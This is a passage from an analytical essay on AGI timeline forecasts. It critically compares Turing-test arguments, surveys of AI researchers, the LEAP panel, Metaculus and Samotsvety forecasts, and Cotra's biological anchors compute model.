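It seems fair to respond that good answers cannot establish that the second mind exists, but the man's failure to notice it doesn't rule it out either. The Chinese room therefore gives a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of understanding, but it does not show that the models that have passed understand nothing.

### Rapaport's two judges

Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the result of Turing's test depends on the judge, and that language models have passed with the general public but failed with experts. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Rapaport contrasts friendly conversation with aggressive probing. A "credulous" judge chats with the system, notices nothing odd and accepts it as intelligent, while an "incredulous" judge is an expert who checks for particular abilities and finds some missing.

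Turing appears to have preferred judges from the general public. His forecast specified an average interrogator, and in the 1952 broadcast he wanted a jury "who should not be expert about machines". Rapaport nonetheless urges judges to lean towards disbelief, because people who think a system is intelligent tend to trust what it produces. He once searched for the actor David Alan Grier and got an AI summary that wrongly merged the actor with a professor of the same name.

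Rapaport also lists 18 things an incredulous judge might require. They include making and carrying out plans, remembering earlier conversations, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. In January 2026 he found no evidence that language models could make plans of their own. He acknowledged that his list might soon be out of date, and it now is, because AI agents routinely plan and carry out long tasks.

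The list fits awkwardly with the rest of his essay. Rapaport argues that we should judge a system only by its output, not by how it produces that output, just as we judge people without looking at their neurons. But he then objects that language models draw inferences without a "reasoning module". If the inferences are good, a judge who sees only the output has no grounds for that objection.

### Evidence for "genuine" thinking

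A critic might still deny that a program genuinely thinks even if it passes every version of the test. Whether anyone can forecast genuine thinking then depends on what evidence the critic would accept.

Some critics want a system to show more kinds of behaviour than Turing's test requires. Much of Rapaport's list is behaviour of this kind, and a forecaster can predict when systems will show it, because we can observe whether a system recalls last month's conversation, or notices that its plan has gone wrong and changes it. Other items seem observable but aren't. Rapaport grants that language models ask questions but doubts that "real curiosity" prompts them, and we can't tell from a question whether curiosity prompted it.

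Other critics want to know what goes on inside the machine. Searle thought that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he held that it would need the same causal powers as a brain, meaning whatever it is about brains that produces understanding. This could in principle become a forecast if someone named the relevant mechanism and said how to look for it, but Searle never did. Researchers have found internal organisation in language models that could support a kind of understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz describe. This hasn't ended the argument, partly because few critics had said beforehand what finding would persuade them.

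On the strict reading of Jefferson's objection, no behaviour or measurement could ever be enough to show that a program thinks. Suppose one forecaster says programs will genuinely think by 2037 and another says they never will, but they agree about everything anyone will be able to observe. In 2038 each could claim to have been right, and no result could count against either of them. The date 2037 therefore adds nothing that anyone could check.

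Turing thought the question of whether machines think was meaningless, though it can be meaningful even if we cannot settle it, like the question of whether another person is in pain. Still, a forecaster who wants to be scored has to replace genuine thinking with something observable, such as a level of performance, a specified mechanism or general agreement. Turing's second forecast used general agreement. We could use a survey to check whether most educated people now speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument. Rapaport says that ordinary usage has changed but educated opinion remains divided.

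### Survey dates for subjective experience

Researchers have asked for dates for conscious AI despite this difficulty. The surveys by Dreksler and colleagues and by Caviola and Saad share a median of 2050 for an even chance, but they differ on whether it will happen at all. The median AI researcher questioned by Dreksler and colleagues gave a 10% chance that it never would, and the median member of the American public gave 25%. Caviola and Saad's median of 73% for its ever happening leaves 27% for never. (These are typical probabilities, not the share of people who answered "never".)

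Dreksler and colleagues also asked about 2024, the year of the survey. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by then, and the median member of the public gave 5%. That year has passed, but nobody can yet judge how accurate these estimates were.

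## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Surveys about performance at least collect dates that people can later check. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by a quarter of them, was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they would never do it.

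*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports both results alongside Müller and Bostrom's own poll from 2012 and 2013. They introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Müller and Bostrom summarise the 50% date as 2040 to 2050 because the four groups they polled gave different answers. Participants in two AGI conferences said 2040, participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI said 2048, and members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI authors both said 2050. The pooled median is 2040 only because the AGI conference participants supplied the most responses, 72 of 170. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association.

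The conference groups also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. The respondents had an interest in the subject, which probably explains much of the contrast with Dartmouth. Only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, so the median for the 90% date would probably be later than 2075 if they were included.

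### How AI Impacts collects and combines its answers

The surveys that Katja Grace has led for AI Impacts draw on a much broader group. The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published at any of six leading venues the year before. They found about 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies. They kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong opinions about AI would not be especially likely to respond. They also offered $50 for taking part, after people offered payment in a pilot replied much more often.

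The response rate was 15% in 2023, about 17% in 2022 and somewhat higher in 2016. Rates this low could have biased the results, although 10% is typical for a mailing list of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and that those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about eleven years sooner than the others did. If everyone had replied, the forecast date would therefore have been slightly earlier.

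The wording of the questions matters far more. Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" version). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the "fixed-years" version). For HLMI, the last figure is 40 years, a mistake in the 2016 survey that Grace and colleagues kept for consistency. Someone with a settled view should describe the same probability curve in either version. The median answers below come from Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey for AI Impacts.

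| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

Respondents asked to name dates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The versions were assigned at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

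To combine the two versions, they first had to turn each person's three answers into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today, climbs and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine its form: a shape k, and a scale θ that stretches it over more or fewer years. Suppose a respondent gives probability p₁ for a date t₁ years away, and likewise p₂ for t₂ and p₃ for t₃. If F(t) is the curve's value after t years, the computer picks the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

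(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The group forecast for any year is the average of all N individual curves at that year,

(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

and the survey's 50% date is the year when this average reaches one half. If we process the two versions separately, that happens after 17 years for the people who named dates and after 34 for those who named probabilities. The published HLMI date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

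A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors largely cancel out in the group forecast, which barely moved when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

Averaging the probabilities has a larger effect. For full automation within 20 years, the median answer was 2% but the mean was 12%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Those answers are largely why the published curve reaches 10% as early as 2037. Respondents who named their own 10% date gave a median of 40 years, or 2063.

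The method also poorly represents the views of people who think the event may never happen, since every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% date of full automation was about one million years, so at most about 1% of respondents can have written "never". Many more people chose "never" on Müller and Bostrom's form, perhaps partly because it had a box for that answer.

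### The results from 2016 to 2023

The definitions of HLMI and full automation both tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

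The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027 between the last two surveys.

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for full automation first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. The 2023 change was too large to be chance, and it appears in every wording of the question. Even the wording of the HLMI question that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022. The questions hardly changed between surveys, so the comparison over time is more trustworthy than any single date.

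Individual researchers disagree widely. In Adamczewski's analysis, which pools the HLMI and full automation answers, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Most seem unaware of the disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

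### Sixty-nine years between two similar events

In all three surveys, respondents gave full automation a lower probability than HLMI for any given year. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but their probability for full automation did not reach 20% until 2051. These answers seem inconsistent. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Full automation should then become feasible no later than HLMI, and respondents should give it at least as high a probability for any given year.

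Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But because the survey assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and they list several possibilities.

The instructions differed in that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for a war or an economic collapse. This can't explain much of the gap. To get from 50% by 2047 to less than 20%, the other respondents would have had to put the chance of such a disruption above 60% and assume that it would stop AI progress completely.

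Respondents' own examples count against another possible explanation, that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". When the survey asked for a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), so many AI researchers apparently expect their own profession to be among the last to be automated. Robotics is not the main obstacle to automating most jobs in these fields.

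Another possibility is that respondents took full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review for RAND, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents, who spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, could well have made it too.

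The order of the questions seems the most convincing explanation. Before people reached the question on full automation, they had estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be automated last. Full automation includes the hardest job to automate, so someone who has just pictured that job will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical task.

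If that is right, the later date is the more carefully considered, but another result from the same survey favours the earlier one. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 years for full automation. The projection ignores any acceleration and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the last part of the distance is no harder than the rest.

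Respondents probably worked out their answers on the spot, and the wording probably influenced which obstacles occurred to them, since they cannot all have been reporting a date they already had in mind. Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large make even the combined answer to any one question a poor guide to the truth. They still think the survey is worth having, because researchers know the technology well and the alternative is to rely on someone else's guesses.

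Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and merges the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Merging is fairer than choosing whichever date suits an argument, though 2073 is an average of two very different sets of answers and few respondents may believe it. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. All seven gave the HLMI date, 2047, and only one also gave the full automation date, 2116. As a result, many readers will have seen only 2047 presented as the view of AI researchers.

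These figures are now three years old. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and said in a July 2025 comment on AlexChalk's (2025) forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results "should be out soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, and the 2024 results do not seem to have appeared since. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported on a newer survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, but this finding does not show when they expect human-level AI.

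### The LEAP panel's forecast of 2050

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters. The institute asked them about AGI in the eighth wave of questions, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying by that 80%, as before, gives the experts' overall chance of AGI as about 20% by 2039 and slightly lower by 2037.

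It is surprising that the superforecasters expect advanced AI sooner than the experts do, because they used to be very sceptical. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, they gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The 2060 and 2047 forecasts use different definitions, so they don't show a shift of exactly thirteen years, but other answers also suggest that the superforecasters' expectations of AI have risen. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate how important a technology AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as the experts' 0.20.

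The LEAP experts' date is harder to reconcile with the earlier surveys. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must do everything more cheaply than a person. AGI in LEAP's sense should therefore arrive sooner in most scenarios, and LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023. Yet the experts gave 2050, or later still without the condition attached to their forecast, while the researchers had given 2047 for HLMI.

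LEAP's date may be later partly because its panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than AI scientists do. Its standard is also higher in one way, since the system has to outperform a top professional in every field. And the panelists were predicting when a majority of their colleagues would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes, so the two dates are weak evidence of whether opinion has changed.

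In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid", and reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the two are different. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to agree afterwards on what happened. The most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then zero, so the forecaster could reasonably answer 0% instead of 30%. The institute corrected its description but maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

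### What the panel had not seen

Some of the survey's questions were going out of date while it was still open. The institute had asked about time horizons, meaning the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left.

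The panelists also gave dates for an eight-hour time horizon at the same success rate. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Members of the public, whom the institute surveys separately, said 2037.

The mathematical results of late 2026 were a bigger surprise. The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are a handful of famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given AI an even chance of solving problems of this kind within 27 years, or by around 2050. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, the LEAP experts' 60% comes to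 about 4% a year, which implies less than a 10% chance of such a result before the end of 2026.

This proof does not justify moving the AGI date fourteen years earlier. The LEAP definition covers every mostly non-physical occupation, and mathematics is only one of them, so the date depends on whichever is hardest for AI. Still, the error is in the same direction as the one on time horizons. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts, and especially superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress more generally.

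Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is more directly relevant to the date, because faster research should bring every kind of ability sooner. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

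The experts' median of 2050 is 24 years after 2026. If they assumed progress would continue at its historical rate, and the whole field now moved permanently at twice that rate, the 24 years would shrink to 12 and the median would become roughly 2038. But METR's figure is for one company, and some panelists had presumably allowed for acceleration already. The pace could also keep rising, which would make the date earlier.

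The institute does not appear to have asked for new AGI dates since. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next wave, which took place in May and June and covered possible harms. The wave after that covered benefits such as longer life expectancy. The panel's latest figure is therefore still 2050, which reflects what the experts thought in the spring of 2026.

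## Crowd forecasts on Metaculus and from the Samotsvety group

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's dates for AGI are more current than the LEAP panel's. In early December 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the harder of its two AGI questions was 15 April 2030, twenty years before the LEAP experts' median. About 1,900 people had made a forecast.

### How Metaculus weights recent forecasts

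When a question asks for a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve by moving sliders. Metaculus combines the curves into what it calls the Community Prediction. As Metaculus explains, it keeps only the newest forecast from each person and numbers these from 1, the oldest, to N, the newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to

e^√n.

For yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction is a weighted median of the forecasts. For dates, Metaculus averages the forecasters' cumulative probability curves using the same weights and publishes the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

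The formula gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 have about as much weight as the other 1,840 combined. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that roughly √N new forecasts (44 when N is 1,900) are enough to change the result substantially.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that a forecast's influence depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not on its age. If nobody forecasts for a year, the old forecasts keep all their influence. Metaculus does withdraw forecasts that users have not renewed, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. But the harder AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so the limit, taken literally, is almost 18 years.

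### The conditions of the two questions

The easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The harder question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Each question has four conditions. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text of the easier question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money betting market that copies the conditions of the harder one.

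| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on puzzles that need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average in a question set covering many academic subjects |
| Problem solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT maths exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming set at the first attempt |
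| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

One system has to do all four, and it must be able to explain an exam answer or describe its progress in the game or the assembly. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together. Aguirre writes that a typical college-educated person could easily meet the easier conditions. The harder ones need only be possible for some humans.

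Judges in the adversarial Turing test are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The academic condition used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average, so forecasts from before and after the change are not for exactly the same event.

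Current systems probably meet three of the easier conditions. Jones and Bergen's experiments are at least as demanding as the Loebner contests were. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the pronoun puzzles in 2023 and 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, where 600 would have been enough, and today's models are far stronger. However, the SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a company that trains on much of the web would struggle to prove it had met that limit. *Montezuma's Revenge* is the most likely obstacle. No developer seems to have announced that a general-purpose model explored every room within the time limit, and developers have little commercial reason to try.

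Models have met the academic condition, one of the harder ones, since 2024, when OpenAI's o1 passed 90%. They very likely meet the harder programming condition too, although developers now rarely report APPS scores. Nobody appears to have successfully staged the two-hour adversarial test or shown a general system building the Ferrari.

Neither question had resolved when Metaculus listed them together in the summer or early autumn of 2026, and the harder one was still open in December. A question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or, if people disagree, a vote by the question's author and two AI experts. In each case, the official date is when somebody first described the successful system in public, which may be long before anyone checks it against the conditions. The answer to the easier question could therefore be a date that has already passed.

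### The harder question from 2022 to 2026

Some accounts of the forecast's history say that AGI was fifty years away in 2020, while others give the date as 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. They are almost certainly describing different questions. The figures of 2032 and 2047 come from a spring 2022 discussion about a sudden fall from 2042 to 2036. The 2042 figure matches the easier question. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published between March and July 2023, gives that question's date as October 2042 about a year before the article, when the harder question was at mid-2057. The two are easy to confuse because the easier question's web address on Metaculus has at times included the words "first artificial general intelligence system".

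The claim of fifty years would put AGI at about 2070. That doesn't fit the easier question, which stood at 2050 in early 2020, so it presumably refers to the harder one. It is plausible but unconfirmed, since the earliest value with even an approximate date is The Decoder's. From then on, the harder question's record looks like this:

| Time | Median | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
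| About spring 2022 | mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | October 2031 | | The Decoder |
| About early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | | Barnett |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
| Summer or early autumn 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | Metaculus |
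| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | | Metaculus |

Nearly all the change happened in about a year. The Decoder attributes the 26-year fall mainly to progress in language models, which is surely right, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period. But some of the fall may have come from new forecasters. The number of people forecasting on the easier question grew from about 20 to 747 by the time of The Decoder's article, and it rose by a quarter in one month of spring 2022. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than existing forecasters did, the weighting formula would have moved the date a long way without anyone changing their mind. The published median doesn't show how much of the fall came from newcomers.

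During 2025 the median moved about three and a half years later. Part of the shift came from time passing without AGI arriving. If the early 2025 curve gave a 10% chance of AGI by October 2025, rescaling the remaining 90% would put the new median where the old curve reached 55%, probably in 2031 or early 2032. The rest of the shift looks like a real loss of confidence, and it coincided with the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 that August.

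By December 2026 the median was back at April 2030, which was now little more than three years away instead of five. Users of the site had listed the November update by Lifland and colleagues among the reasons to expect an earlier date. I would not put much weight on that list, because it also includes the bursting of an AI investment bubble as something that would hasten AGI.

In late October 2025, the Metaculus crowd forecast a 75% chance of AGI by 2045, and so a less than 75% chance by the end of 2037. A year later, it forecast a 75% chance by October 2036. Metaculus users therefore now see 2037 as a rather late date for AGI.

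### Samotsvety's eight forecasts

Samotsvety is a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Its members met on 21 January 2023 to update their AGI forecasts for a literature review by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI later rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of the judgement-based forecasts.

Their definition uses only an adversarial Turing test, without the robotics and exams. AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that could pass the test against a person who has more general and specific knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, the system must persuade at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human participants.

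This threshold is lower than it sounds. If there are three human participants, the machine only has to rank above one of them. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so it would avoid last place with 75% of the judges, and the definition requires only 50%. The test is difficult because of the opponent who can consult experts.

Samotsvety published each member's forecast:

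| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
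| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |

The eight forecasters' medians average 2041, the year most likely to appear in a list of AGI dates, but none of them gave that year. Six gave earlier medians, and the later ones from F8 and F9 raised the average. The median of the eight is 2038.

The single year 2041 also doesn't show that the forecasters agreed much more about the near future than about the distant one. All eight gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, but the 90% dates of those who had one are as much as 175 years apart. F1 has the earliest median but never reaches 90%, because F1 thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever being built. F6 had no 90% date for a similar reason. F4's median is five years later than F1's, yet F4 was much more confident that AGI would arrive this century.

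Samotsvety's average 90% date, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6. Both belong after everyone else, and placing them there gives the group a median of about 2225.

The summary rows give a 95% interval of 2024 to 2059 for the median. This interval measures only how far the members' medians differ from one another, but it could also be misread as a 95% chance of AGI between those years. On average, the members gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. F9's median of 2060 falls outside the interval, and the equivalent interval for the 90% date starts in 2008.

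Averaging the members' probabilities, which keeps more of the information, gives 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Interpolating between each member's dates gives about 45% by 2037. The 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The members thought it would be roughly 20% higher without such a conflict.

These forecasts were also less settled than they look in a table. In late 2022 the group had given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. By the same interpolation, its January forecasts imply slightly more than 50% by late 2042. Samotsvety calls the old figures "a bit lower", which seems an understatement. The members said they had thought about the arguments for longer, used the newest systems and relied less on sceptical estimates drawn from historical base rates. They had not yet seen GPT-4, which came out two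 months later.

### Explicit criteria and self-selected crowds

Metaculus and Samotsvety were both more open about their forecasts than most people who name AGI dates. Metaculus publishes fixed conditions and lets anyone watch the forecast change, and Samotsvety reported its members' disagreements as well as an average.

There is also some evidence that a large crowd forecasts better than a few top forecasters. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared forecasts on up to 1,033 resolved Metaculus questions. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the 5 to 30 people with the best past records did worse on average than everyone combined. One reason may be that someone in a large crowd is always updating, while a small group's forecasts go out of date. But these were all yes-or-no questions, and according to the analysis, forecasts of dates could behave quite differently.

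Metaculus's explicit conditions can miss what people care about. An AI that did most office work could fail because it couldn't fit the small parts of a model car, while one that met all four conditions could still be unable to run a project by itself for a month. The date forecast for the harder question therefore depends partly on expectations about robot hands and about whether anyone will organise the test. *Forecasting AGI* prefers a looser definition on Manifold, the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can, as closer to what AGI means. Samotsvety told its members to follow its definition "in spirit", which avoids failures over minor details but leaves each member to interpret the definition.

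Manifold's copy of the harder question has displayed 2036.4, which happens to be close to 2037. That number is a mean on a scale that runs to 2100, while the Metaculus date is a median, so the six-year gap between them may not reflect a disagreement.

Self-selection is harder to correct for. People who find AI exciting or alarming are more likely to forecast on it, as Samotsvety acknowledges about its own members. Metaculus users can also see the current Community Prediction, so their errors are not independent. Combining forecasts cancels out errors only if the forecasters don't all lean the same way.

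One question in the 2022 forecasting tournament used conditions similar to those on Metaculus, so it offers a rough check on the site's forecast. The superforecasters' median was 2060, close to the mid-2057 on Metaculus that spring, so self-selection had not obviously distorted the site's forecast by then, though it may have since. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* gives 2081 for the same superforecasters, apparently because it defines AGI differently, using their answers about when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

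Both crowds have proven their skill only over short periods. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts had beaten simple baselines, but it could check only questions that had already resolved. Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months. That record is good evidence that its members can forecast up to a year ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast as far as 2041. F7 and F9 gave 2250 as their 90% date, which cannot be checked in their lifetimes.

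## Forecasts from models of computing power and task length

Unlike members of a forecasting crowd, someone who builds a model has to show how they arrived at a date. They pick a quantity that has been growing steadily, estimate how much of it a given level of AI requires, and calculate when it will reach that amount. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and rerun the calculation. Waltz built such a model in 1988 using the speed and memory of computers. Later forecasters have used the amount of computation that goes into training an AI and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish.

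### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take.

The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a thousandth of the figure Waltz had used. Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, so the total is

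10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

The largest anchor, evolution, is an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations. The other four start from the size of the human genome or from a neural network comparable to the brain. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three versions of the network anchor, which differ in how long the system has to act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, doubting that developers could match the efficiency of a child's learning. That doubt was sound, because OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not transformative in this sense.

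Cotra then projected when the computation would become affordable. She assumed that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US GDP. Her resulting median forecast was about 2050.

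In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036, which suggests a little under 40% by 2037. The median moved partly because Cotra adopted a less demanding criterion, an AI that could take over AI research. Such an AI seemed easier to train and would probably lead to the other capabilities fairly quickly.

Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress has turned out to be the most wrong. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Hardware prices have stayed much closer to her assumption. The table shows the number of doublings in what a developer can afford since 2020, when training GPT-3 cost around $5 million.

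| Source of growth | Doublings by 2050 at Cotra's rates | Doublings by 2035 with an eight-month halving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 12 | 6 |
| Better algorithms | 12 | 22.5 |
| More spending | about 16 | about 12.5 |
| Total | about 40 | about 41 |

Correcting this one input therefore moves the date from 2050 to about 2035. The ends of Epoch AI's range give about 2031 and 2040, so 2037 falls among the corrected dates. But this calculation is rough, and it ignores the ceiling Cotra put on the total gain from algorithms. It also keeps the anchors, which may be the weakest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs.

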